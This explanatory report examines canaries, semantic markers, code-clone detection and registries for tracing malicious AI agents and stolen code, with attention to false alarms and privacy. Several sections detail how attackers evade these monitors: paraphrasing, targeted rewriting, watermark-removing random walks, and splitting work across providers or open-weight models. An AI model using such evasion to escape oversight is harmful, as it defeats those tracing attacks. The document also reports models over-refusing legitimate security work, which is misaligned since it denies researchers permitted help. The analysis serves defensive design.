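1. The authority puts canaries in material that the agent will read, such as a reply to a scam message.
2. It notes when the agent read the material, and sends the canaries and a narrow time window to each provider.
3. Each provider searches its own logs for that window.
4. A provider that finds matching sessions ranks them, then investigates the accounts itself or reports them to the authority.

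The authority never sees other customers' sessions, but it needs a way to reach the agent. This is easy if the agent answers messages. Otherwise, the authority has to guess where the agent will go next.

If the agent's owner isn't trying to hide, an exact string such as the reference code `RMA-7T4Q19` is enough, although speech recognition may transcribe the code incorrectly or the agent may lose it when summarising old messages. An owner who wants to hide can paraphrase everything before the model reads it, which destroys exact strings as it destroyed the New York identifiers.

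Exact strings survived best where the agent needed them. In one test, a filter that did not specifically target canaries removed identifying strings from web pages. Of the canaries in file names, 90 percent still reached the model, compared with 24 percent of those in page metadata. Filtering also reduced the share of hacking challenges the agent solved, from 46 percent without a filter to 27 percent with this one and 9 percent with one that specifically targeted canaries.

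### Four requirements for a semantic canary

Chocron and colleagues use properties that can appear in many different wordings, such as a caller's anger or the style of a small local business's website. Each property is common on its own, so the authority secretly draws a combination of *k* properties from a list of *n* and works them into the material. The provider runs a classifier trained to recognise the properties and reports any session that contains at least *m* of the *k*.

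The attacker may know the whole list, as well as *k* and *m*, but not which properties the authority drew. To withstand such an attacker, the list has to meet four requirements:

- **Size:** it is much longer than the number of properties drawn, so the attacker can't easily guess the draw.
- **Uniformity:** the properties are about equally common in ordinary material, so none is rare enough to be an obvious target. Chocron and colleagues checked each candidate against 500 ordinary items and dropped the rarest and the most common.
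- **Ordinariness:** a planted property looks natural where it appears.
- **Relevance to the task:** the agent needs the information that the property conveys, so removing it makes the agent worse at its job.

Suppose the list has 30 properties, the authority draws 5, and the provider requires 3. There are 142,506 possible draws. To escape, the attacker has to remove at least three of the five. If he removes 10 of the 30 properties from everything his agent reads, his chance of success is

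[C(10,3) × C(20,2) + C(10,4) × C(20,1) + C(10,5)] / C(30,5) = 27,252 / 142,506 ≈ 0.19,

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Removing 20 properties raises his chance to 81 percent, and he can be certain only if he removes 28. By then, if the fourth requirement holds, little of use is left.

### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested canaries in conversations, web pages and hacking. They generated about 200,000 conversations with a language model, using 30 writing patterns as canaries. They also marked 10,000 real web pages with properties from a list of 28, mostly types of site, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages. In the hacking test, an agent running a small model attempted 15 purpose-built challenges whose pages had properties from the same list.

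The table shows results with five canaries. In the last attack, the attacker knows the list and replaces every listed property he finds with a different one.

| Setting | Canaries required | Found, no attack | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked items matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 97% | 96% | 94% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96% | 83% | 19% | 1.5% |
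| Hacking sessions | 4 of 5 | 96% | 93% | 71% | 3.6% |

General rephrasing defeats exact strings but did little damage to these markers. Targeted rewriting worked well only on conversations. Chocron and colleagues explain that a web page repeats its purpose in its headings, menus and text, so a rewrite tends to miss some of it, while a short message may express a property only once.

It is less clear whether evasion harms the attacker. In conversations with nine canaries, targeted rewriting doubled the length of the messages and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers. In the hacking test, it cut the share of challenges solved from 39 to 17 percent with six canaries, and from 31 to 9 percent with seven. But with five canaries, as in the table, the agent solved 25 percent with the rewriting and 21 percent without it. Each figure comes from only 28 sessions, so the difference may be due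 to chance, but the five-canary result gives no sign that evasion hurt the attacker.

An attacker who also knows *m* can make his agent ignore anything with at least *m* listed properties. This avoids every match but also discards a lot of ordinary material. With stricter settings than those in the table, the agent ignored 84 percent of unmarked conversations, 46 percent of unmarked web pages and 43 percent of unmarked hacking sessions. A scam would be hard to run if the agent ignored five out of six people who replied.

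The detection rates may be somewhat inflated. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more to find, and the two were not compared at equal length. The false-match rate for hacking was measured on only 150 sessions.

### From a live agent to a stolen codebase

An authority tracing an agent knows roughly when the agent read the canary, so the provider searches only a short period. A thief might upload stolen code at any time over several years, so the provider would have to check every request. At the stricter settings, the false-match rate for conversations was 0.2 percent. At that rate, a single search of 100,000 sessions would produce 200 false matches, which people could review. A provider that handled a million sessions a day would get 2,000 false matches daily, probably too many for people to review.

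A thief also has more freedom than a live agent because he still has the original file and doesn't need to reverse the targeted rewriting. When Chocron and colleagues tried to reverse it, the result contained only about 70 percent of the original names and numbers.

The owner has less freedom than the authority because he can't add randomly drawn properties to working software without changing what it does. He could plant them in decoy documents instead, or register a combination of choices that his programmers have already made. A payments company's code might round half-pennies down, check the daily limit before the expiry date, retry a failed bank connection four times, and store refunds as negative payments. If each choice appeared in one program in ten, and the choices were independent, one program in 10,000 would contain all four. The choices probably aren't independent, since programmers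 follow the same standards and copy the same examples.

These choices meet the fourth requirement if the thief wants to find security flaws, because a flaw may depend on the order of the checks or on what happens when a connection fails. They matter less if he only wants a summary. He could also submit the code one function at a time, and each might contain only one of the four choices. Chocron and colleagues didn't test semantic canaries on stolen source code, so this use remains a proposal.

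### What a structural match keeps

Software can also compare how programs work without needing a list of properties. Take this function, which checks whether a payment would exceed a card's daily limit:

```python
def check_card_limit(card, amount):
    limit = card.daily_limit
    total = card.spent_today + amount
    if total > limit:
        return False
    return True
```

Here it is after someone has renamed everything, swapped the second and third lines, and reversed the addition:

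```python
def f12(a, b):
    c = b + a.p
    d = a.q
    if c > d:
        return False
    return True
```

A registry that searches for `check_card_limit` or `daily_limit` finds nothing. Fingerprints that ignore names do slightly better. With every name replaced by the same placeholder, the longest run of tokens that the two versions share is 11, one short of the 12 that guaranteed a match in the earlier winnowing example. A shorter run might still produce a match, but these runs consist of code that appears in many other functions.

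A structural match uses a different description of the program. A *syntax tree* shows how the program's parts nest, such as a comparison inside an `if` statement. A *control-flow graph* shows the order in which the parts can run. In both versions, it contains one test with two outcomes. A *data-flow graph* shows where each value comes from. In both versions, the function adds its second input to a field of the first, compares the total with another field, and returns `False` if the total is larger. Renaming and reordering leave that description unchanged.

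The description also matches a function that checks whether a new file will fit in a user's online storage. That function adds the file's size to the space already used and compares the total with the user's quota. A function this short is therefore useless as a structural marker. An owner would need a longer function with an unusual structure, or several functions that rarely occur together.

### Learned matching on rewritten code

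Many recent tools learn from examples what to compare. Developers train a model on pairs of programs to distinguish those that do the same job from unrelated pairs. Programmers call two pieces of code that do the same job *clones*, and the hardest clones to recognise share little syntax.

In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 code clone detectors before and after rewriting one program in each pair. They combined 51 kinds of change meant to preserve behaviour, and found no difference in behaviour when they ran a sample of the rewritten programs. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of clones found with the share of reported clones that are genuine. Excluding general-purpose language models, detectors scored above 90 percent in 25 tests on the original code. In 21 of those tests, the rewriting lowered the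 score by at least 10 percentage points.

| Detector | Test programs | Clones found, before and after | Reports that were right, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT (compares tokens) | Java contest entries | 92.8% → 16.0% | 95.4% → 26.3% |
| xASTNN (compares syntax trees) | C contest entries | 98.7% → 88.3% | 99.9% → 92.5% |
| xASTNN | Java methods from real projects | 93.5% → 99.8% | 99.8% → 79.7% |
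| Jev (general-purpose model) | Java contest entries | 99.5% → 85.5% | 100% → 98.3% |

The third row is misleadingly good because, after the rewriting, xASTNN reported almost every pair as a clone, including 98.6 percent of the unrelated ones. Its reports were right 80 percent of the time only because about four in five of the test pairs were clones. In a provider's traffic, where almost nothing comes from a marked file, nearly all its reports would be wrong.

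None of the detectors did well on every dataset. Jev did best on the Java contest entries, but it found only 26 percent of the clones among the Java methods, even before any rewriting.

The type of change mattered more than the amount. Reordering code changed F1 by less than one point in 27 of 29 tests. Adding code that does nothing, or replacing an expression with an equivalent one, lowered F1 far more. On the Java contest entries, CodeBERT's F1 fell by 0.1 points after reordering, 29 after replacement and 74 after adding code. A structural marker that survives the changes in the card example might therefore still fail if a thief adds code that does nothing.

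A registry would have an easier task in one respect, because it would compare a file with an altered copy of itself, and those should have more in common than the pairs in this study. The study's pairs were usually separate solutions to the same problem, one of which the researchers then rewrote. But all the rewriting stayed within one language. A thief could translate the code into another language, which would change the syntax tree more, and these results don't show how well the detectors would work on the translation.

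### What the watermark theorem rules out

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that under certain assumptions an attacker can remove any watermark from a model's output. The theorem relies on a freedom that a code thief doesn't have, so it doesn't settle whether markers in code can always be removed.

The theorem concerns *strong* watermarks, which nobody with limited computing power can remove without making the output noticeably worse. It doesn't rule out *weak* watermarks, which only have to survive particular changes, such as copying or a few edits.

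The first assumption is that the attacker, given a prompt and an answer, can tell whether the answer is as good as the one he started with. The second is that he can make small random changes, that a reasonable share of them preserve quality, and that enough of them can turn any good answer into any other good answer.

The proof describes a random walk, like the one that *Disappearing Ink* later applied to obfuscated programs. The attacker starts with a watermarked essay and makes a small change. If the quality doesn't drop, he keeps the change. Otherwise, he discards it and tries again. After enough steps, the essay no longer depends on the original, and therefore doesn't depend on the watermark's secret key, so the detector is no more likely to flag it than any other unmarked essay.

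If the detector wrongly flags a share ε of unmarked text, the basic version of the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − ε)/2, or 45 percent for ε = 0.1. The division by two comes from assuming that the walk works only for answers of at least median quality. If it works for nearly all answers, the success rate approaches 1 − ε, which is 90 percent in this example. The attacker needs more attempts when fewer changes preserve quality. If half of the changes preserve quality, a walk of 1,000 steps takes about 2,000 attempts.

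Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack on three text watermarks. On average, it brought all three below the usual detection threshold, and GPT-4 rated the quality only slightly worse.

Later tests were less favourable to the attacker. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) found that such attacks removed the watermark 26 percent of the time, but only about 10 percent of the time with quality intact, as judged by people. The best automatic judge of quality reached an F1 of just 77 percent. The walk also mixed slowly. In all 4,555 tests, language models could tell which of two original texts an altered one came from, even after as many as 1,000 steps.

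This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only if its assumptions hold. A text can also lose its watermark and still be recognisable in other ways. That is mildly encouraging for the owner of stolen code, because a registry could compare an altered file with the original, whereas a watermark detector usually has only a key. But searching thousands of originals for a match is much harder than choosing between two.

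A thief can also make small changes to code, since obfuscation tools already make many changes that preserve a program's behaviour. But he can only partly judge the quality of the changed code, because he can't use tests to check whether he has removed a flaw he hasn't found yet.

The biggest difference is which results the attacker can accept. A student hiding that a model wrote his essay can use any other essay that would earn the same grade, even if it says something different. A thief looking for flaws in one company's payment software needs a program with those same flaws, not just one of equal quality, so his walk has far fewer acceptable programs to move to.

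This does not protect names, comments and hidden characters, because a thief can change them and keep the behaviour he wants. The theorem's reasoning applies to them fairly well, although removing them doesn't require a random walk. But a marker that consists of the behaviour itself remains in every version the thief would accept.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can't watermark its response to a prompt with only one good answer, because it can't vary the answer to hide a signal. A registry could still match that answer, but it would also match the same answer from anyone who had worked it out independently.

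### Looser markers and innocent code

The same problem affects any marker that tolerates change. In the conversation tests, the provider found 83 percent of rephrased conversations when it required three of the five canaries to match. Requiring only two raised this to 98 percent, but also raised the share of unmarked conversations that matched from 1.5 to 14 percent.

Even a low rate of false matches produces many of them when a registry is large. One of the more accurate detectors that Xu and colleagues tested, DSFM, wrongly matched 0.18 percent of unrelated pairs of Java contest entries before any rewriting. If the same rate applied to a registry of 10,000 functions, an innocent function would match about 18 of them. Matching on a unique function name avoids this problem but fails as soon as someone renames the function.

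An owner can reduce false matches by registering longer functions, but a thief can then avoid detection more easily by submitting the code in small pieces.

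## False alarms, copied markers and what a provider cannot see

A provider that scans all its traffic for stolen code is looking for something rare, so a check that is almost always right can still raise mostly false alarms.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 involve marked code. Its intake check catches all 1,000 but wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 of the other requests. That produces about 1,000 false alarms (99,999,000 ÷ 100,000), so about half of all alarms are wrong. If the check wrongly flagged only 1 in 10 million of the other requests, it would produce about 10 false alarms, and about 99 percent of alarms would be right.

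These figures depend just as much on how common marked code is. The table shows the same calculation for a provider that receives only 10 such requests a day.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Alarms that are right, with 1,000 marked requests | Alarms that are right, with 10 marked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | 99% | 50% |

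It is hard to say how often stolen code reaches a provider. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, or just over two a day. One account can send thousands of requests, and most of these accounts may never have touched stolen code. The count also leaves out anyone Anthropic missed. It therefore can't replace the invented numbers, but it suggests that the last column deserves as much attention as the one before it.

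A very low false-positive rate is also hard to demonstrate. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, a tester needs about 30 million unmarked requests with no false alarms. University laboratories are unlikely to have that many. The hypothetical provider receives that many in about seven hours, so it could run the check silently for a day and have people examine the matches before it blocked anyone.

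The rate also has to hold for the registry as a whole. If 10,000 owners each register 100 patterns, the registry has a million patterns. To keep the combined rate at 1 in 10 million, the average pattern can wrongly match only one request in 10^13, or about one every 270 years at this provider. A random 128-bit identifier easily meets that standard, but an ordinary function name probably doesn't. Hussein and Samy expect false alarms to come from overly broad patterns, common substrings, copied boilerplate and legitimate reuse of shared components. A few bad patterns may well cause most of the false alarms, in which case removing them would help a lot.

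False alarms also tend to affect the same people repeatedly. A developer whose project contains a function name that happens to match a signature will trigger the check every time he asks about that file, so 1,000 false alarms might mean 20 developers interrupted 50 times each. Hussein and Samy suggest grouping matches by session, limiting repeated alerts and remembering approvals, which would spare these developers most of the interruptions.

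Even a correct match may not involve misuse. If 900 of the 1,000 marked requests come from the owner's programmers, who have permission to use AI tools, at most 100 are worth investigating. The owner could give the registry a list of approved workspaces, but an intruder who took over an account in one of them would be approved too.

### Unforgeable identifiers can still be copied

The identifiers that Raz and colleagues designed are extremely unlikely to match by accident, and nobody can make a new one without the owner's key. But anyone who has a marked file can copy its identifier into an unrelated file, and a check that only looks the identifier up in a list will accept it there.

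A digital signature doesn't prevent this. In the New York design, the owner signs a file number, so a valid signature shows that the owner once issued that number, but not that the surrounding text is his.

People can copy an identifier by accident. One stored in look-alike letters fits in about the first 400 characters of a document, so an employee who reuses the opening paragraphs in a public help page may publish the whole identifier. Anyone who then asks an AI model about that page will set off an alarm. Someone could also copy an identifier deliberately, to send the owner many false alerts or to get other people's work blocked. For example, if someone put a bank's identifier in a popular open-source library, the library's users would look as if they had stolen from the bank.

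The owner can prevent this by binding the identifier to the content. They hash the visible text and sign the hash together with the file number. The provider removes the hidden characters from the text it receives, hashes the rest the same way, and checks the signature against the result. If the marker has been copied into an unrelated file, the hash is different and the check fails.

A marker bound to a hash of the text fails if anyone changes a comma in the original. Normalising the text before hashing would let the marker survive re-wrapped lines and curled quotation marks, but not a real edit or a partial copy. Binding protects innocent people from false alarms caused by copied identifiers, but it also makes the marker much easier for a thief to break.

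Binding each identifier to a smaller piece of code reduces the problem. Suppose a file has 40 functions, each with its own signed identifier. If a programmer edits four of them, the other 36 identifiers still work. Anyone who copies an identifier into another file also has to copy its function for the identifier to work, so that file does contain marked code. But a signed identifier takes 280 zero-width characters, so this file would need 11,200, which a code editor would very likely detect.

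A looser kind of binding stores fingerprints of each marked file beside its identifier. The provider would accept an identifier only if the incoming text also shared, say, a fifth of the file's fingerprints. An edited copy would usually pass and an unrelated file would fail. However, the provider could then search for the fingerprints directly, without hidden identifiers. The identifier would still help the provider find the right file quickly and rule out coincidence, but the owner might reasonably decide that it wasn't worth planting.

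### When two owners claim the same pattern

Patterns based on names can collide even if nobody copies anything. Suppose the payments company registers `check_card_limit` and a bank registers `card_limit`. The shorter name is part of the longer one, so whenever someone uploads the payments company's code, the bank's pattern matches too.

The provider then has to decide whom to tell, without revealing either company's patterns to the other. Hussein and Samy mention three options but don't choose between them:

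- A fixed rule could pick one owner, such as whoever registered first. The alert might then go to the wrong company and tell it about somebody else's leak.
- A warning that a collision has occurred, without naming an owner, avoids that mistake but gives nobody enough information to investigate.
- A vague alert to both companies reaches the right one, though it may not say which file leaked.

Hussein and Samy expect providers to adopt different policies, so the same stolen file could lead one provider to alert the bank and another to alert the payments company. Keyed hashes make collisions harder to prevent, because a registry can't use the hashes of two names to detect that one name contains the other. They propose research into *secure multiparty comparison*, which lets two parties find out whether their secrets match without revealing them to each other.

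A company might also register code that it doesn't own, which Hussein and Samy call "squatting". They say their system guards against this by weighing combinations of patterns, their rarity and their provenance. They don't publish the rules or thresholds, so outsiders can't judge how well this would work.

Someone who registered names from a popular open-source library would receive an alert whenever a user at a participating provider asked about code containing those names. Setting the policy to "block" could also stop those users from working. The registry could catch this kind of claim by searching public code and rejecting any name that already appears in many projects.

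Ownership of private code is harder to verify. A thief could register names from stolen code before the real owner does, and then receive alerts about the owner's programmers. The registry can record who registered a name first, but that shows only who had the code on that date. Ownership is easier to test in GitHub's secret scanning programme, because a company that issues keys can show that it controls them by cancelling one. A registry would probably have to verify each company's identity and penalise false claims.

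Even an honest owner could learn more than they should. Hussein and Samy suggest registering copyright headers or root package names to measure how much a company's own teams use AI. This works for code that never leaves the company, but if the company also publishes some of its packages, the same patterns would count AI use by its customers and competitors, who never agreed to take part.

### Who gets blocked by mistake

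Security researchers are especially likely to set off false alarms, because their work looks most like an attack. Many companies invite outsiders to look for flaws in their software and pay for what they find. An invited researcher might ask a model about marked code as part of that work, and the marker can't show that he has permission. *Defensive Refusal Bias* found that models already refuse some legitimate security work, and blocking requests that contain marked code would add to those refusals.

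A copied identifier can also stop a researcher from using a model to examine malware. If the malware's author has pasted a valid identifier into the code, a provider that blocks marked files will refuse to analyse it, much as trigger text can make a model refuse. The author would need to know only that the provider blocks files containing the identifier, and nothing about the model's safeguards.

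Someone using an open-source library can innocently trigger a match if a software owner has copied that library into its product and registered a name from it as a marker. A customer with a licence to the source code can also trigger a match, as can a company that bought a business whose previous owner registered the code years ago.

These people would have trouble correcting the mistake. The message in the Husn prototype begins "Your organization, ACME CORPORATION", which makes sense to an Acme employee but not to a volunteer who has never heard of Acme. It directs him to Acme's security team, so he has to explain his private work to a company that may suspect him of theft. A provider could handle appeals itself and at least see the file, but it wouldn't know who has a licence.

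### Choosing a response

The possible responses divide the costs differently between owners, innocent users and attackers.

| Response to a match | Harm prevented | Harm to innocent users | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | The provider's model stops helping at once | Work stops until someone lifts the block | The file is probably marked |
| Ask for approval | The same, if the reviewer refuses | A delay, and perhaps questions from a stranger | Much the same, as soon as the session pauses |
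| Alert silently | None directly, but the owner can respond | No interruption, but a record of their work | Nothing |
| Wait for several matches | Less, because uploads with only one match go through | Fewer interruptions | Nothing until the provider acts |

Blocking prevents the most harm when an attack can't continue without the model, as in the New York ransomware test. It achieves much less with stolen source code, because the thief can take the code to another provider. A silent alert lets the thief get an answer, but the owner learns of the theft and can respond. If the owner didn't already know about the theft, an alert is probably more useful than a block that delays the thief by an hour.

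Approval requires somebody to review every match. In the invented example with 1,000 true and 1,000 false matches a day, reviews of ten minutes each would take about 333 hours, the work of some 42 people on eight-hour shifts. Owners would share this work unevenly, since whoever registered the most ordinary names would have the most to review. Programmers also work at night, when a small company may have nobody available to approve anything.

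Requiring two matches before raising an alarm can greatly reduce false alarms if the matches are independent. If two patterns each wrongly match 1 request in 100,000, both will match the same request by chance only once in 10 billion requests, or about once every 100 days at the invented provider. But two names from the same copied library tend to appear together. If one in ten false matches for the first name also contains the second, the provider would still have 100 false alarms a day. Owners should therefore combine patterns from unrelated parts of their code.

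Users may also resent a silent alert when they discover it, even if it never interrupted them, and the table doesn't capture this well. Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026) describes how a researcher inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a hidden channel that encoded where its traffic was going. The article treats the secrecy itself as a breach of trust. The tracker wasn't a registry of stolen code, but users could react similarly if they discovered such a registry the same way.

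A provider could avoid some of this by announcing that it runs a registry while keeping the patterns secret. The announcement would give thieves more reason to suspect markers, but it could also deter some employees from submitting restricted code, since they would know the provider might notice it.

### Providers that don't take part

A registry covers only the providers that check it. Suppose those providers handle 60 percent of all AI requests involving code. A careless employee uses whatever tool he has, so there is roughly a 60 percent chance that its provider checks the registry. A thief who knows which providers take part can choose another, so the chance of catching him stays close to zero until almost every useful provider has joined.

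Hussein and Samy argue that providers will want to take part because large customers demand it, and because helping someone analyse stolen code could damage a provider's reputation or create legal risk. But those customers would also be asking the provider to check everyone else's private work. A provider that declined could advertise its privacy and attract users who object to scanning, few of whom would be thieves. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (December 2026) is a sign that at least one provider is studying planted tokens that it can check while a model runs.

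Attackers can also divide their work among several providers. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe an intrusion, discovered by researchers in February 2026, that used both OpenAI's GPT models and Claude against Mexican government bodies and water utilities. They warn that if this becomes common, no single observer will have enough data to detect an attack reliably.

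A shared registry would help here if the providers involved consulted it. Husn receives only pseudonyms for users, so it couldn't link one person's accounts at different providers. It could still detect that two files from the same private codebase had appeared at two providers within an hour, which neither provider could detect alone. A rule that requires several matches should therefore count them across providers. Otherwise, an attacker could send one file to each provider and never reach the threshold.

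### Models that run without a provider

Mittelsteadt and colleagues are particularly concerned about capable open models run on private hardware, beyond the reach of any model provider or cloud host. But many people pay a hosting company to run open-weight models for them. The host receives their text, so it could run an intake check just as the developer of a closed model could.

A thief with suitable hardware is limited mainly by what the model can do. Open-weight models have generally been weaker than the best closed ones, but stolen code stays useful for some time, so he can wait for them to improve. Suppose, for illustration, that an open-weight model matches today's best closed model in six months. Gurov found that half of all lines of code change, disappear or move to another file within 1.3 years. At a steady rate, about three quarters of the stolen lines would still be in place after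 six months, along with many of their flaws.

The delay helps the owner only if he uses it, for instance by having the best closed model examine his code now and fixing what it finds before a thief can run anything as good. This matters more as models improve. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found two closed models that could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion from start to finish. The simulated networks were small and weakly defended. Once an open-weight model can do the same, an attacker could use it with no provider to notice him.

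### Checking private text without keeping it

A provider has to examine private requests to detect stolen code, but it may not need to store them. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service for business customers that combines automated monitoring for misuse with *zero data retention*, a setting under which the provider doesn't keep what customers send. An intake check could similarly compare each request with the list and then discard it.

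Even a false alarm leaves an outside company with a little information about someone's private project. If the alert includes the file path, it can reveal a lot, such as the name of an unannounced product.

Involving another company also creates another place for data to leak. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security firm Dragos planted canary tokens in about two million AI prompts. Dragos found three provider breaches, stolen prompts, and providers that ignored zero-data-retention settings.

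Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes the experiment, which ran from July to November and used fake passwords, keys and web addresses that no legitimate system would touch. In the worst case, someone stole a couple of hundred fake Amazon Web Services keys, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Several resellers in a marketplace for AI services could also read and keep customers' prompts with standard logging, without exploiting any flaw. Like any bait, the fakes let Dragos detect only the people who used them.

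The experiment involved AI providers and resellers rather than a registry, but it is a good argument against the simplest version of Husn, in which providers send their customers' text to the registry. A single breach of the registry could expose text from every participating provider. Sending fingerprints instead of the text reduces this danger. Alternatively, the registry could send its pattern list to the providers, so that no customer text leaves them. But every provider would then hold every owner's patterns, and thieves could learn what to remove from a leak at any one of them.

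If a thief uses a model through a reseller, the company running the model may see only the reseller's account. The company could still find a marker in the text, but it would need the reseller's help to tell which customer sent it. Blocking the reseller's account would cut off all of its customers.

### Agent identifiers and shared alerts

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose several ways to detect AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Two of their ideas could fill some of the gaps that markers leave.

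One is an *agent identifier*, a lasting credential that accompanies an agent's traffic and that others can verify cryptographically. A power company could record the identifier of each agent that connects to its systems. If the same agent later behaved suspiciously at a water utility, the two utilities could compare records. Unlike a marker, the identifier doesn't depend on what the agent reads, so it could help trace an attack like GTG-1002's, in which the agent scanned networks from outside.

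An attacker has no reason to give his agent an honest identifier, and an agent running on an open-weight model at home may have none. The scheme would therefore work best once most legitimate agents carry identifiers and a missing one stands out. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that governments require or encourage operators of critical infrastructure to adopt agent identifiers. Identifiers can also be stolen, much as markers can be copied. *Runtime attestation*, which is evidence of what software is running, is a partial answer, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues call for research to make it more robust.

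Using the same identifier everywhere makes it useful but reduces privacy, because organisations that compare records can follow an innocent person's agent from bank to electricity supplier to hospital. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to prepare for comparing identifiers across organisations, and they recommend investing in privacy-preserving technology. An agent could have a different pseudonym at each organisation, with an authority linking them only when there is evidence of an attack. This would protect most users, but it would slow investigators down and require everyone to trust the authority.

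The other idea is to share alerts. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a standard format for reports about dangerous agents and an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, an existing body for sharing threat information. AI companies, cloud platforms and others would use the new exchange to combine what they have seen. This could connect a marker match at one provider with suspicious behaviour at another, even if neither seemed serious alone.

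The exchange would also spread mistakes. If ten providers the size of the hypothetical one each contributed 1,000 false alarms a day, it would receive 10,000 a day. A developer wrongly flagged by one provider could lose access to the others without knowing where the accusation came from. To limit the damage, providers could state how confident they were in each alert and have it expire unless someone confirmed it. They would also need a way to withdraw alerts, and recipients would have to act on the withdrawals. None of this requires sharing the user's text, but without the text, an alert is harder for anyone else to check.
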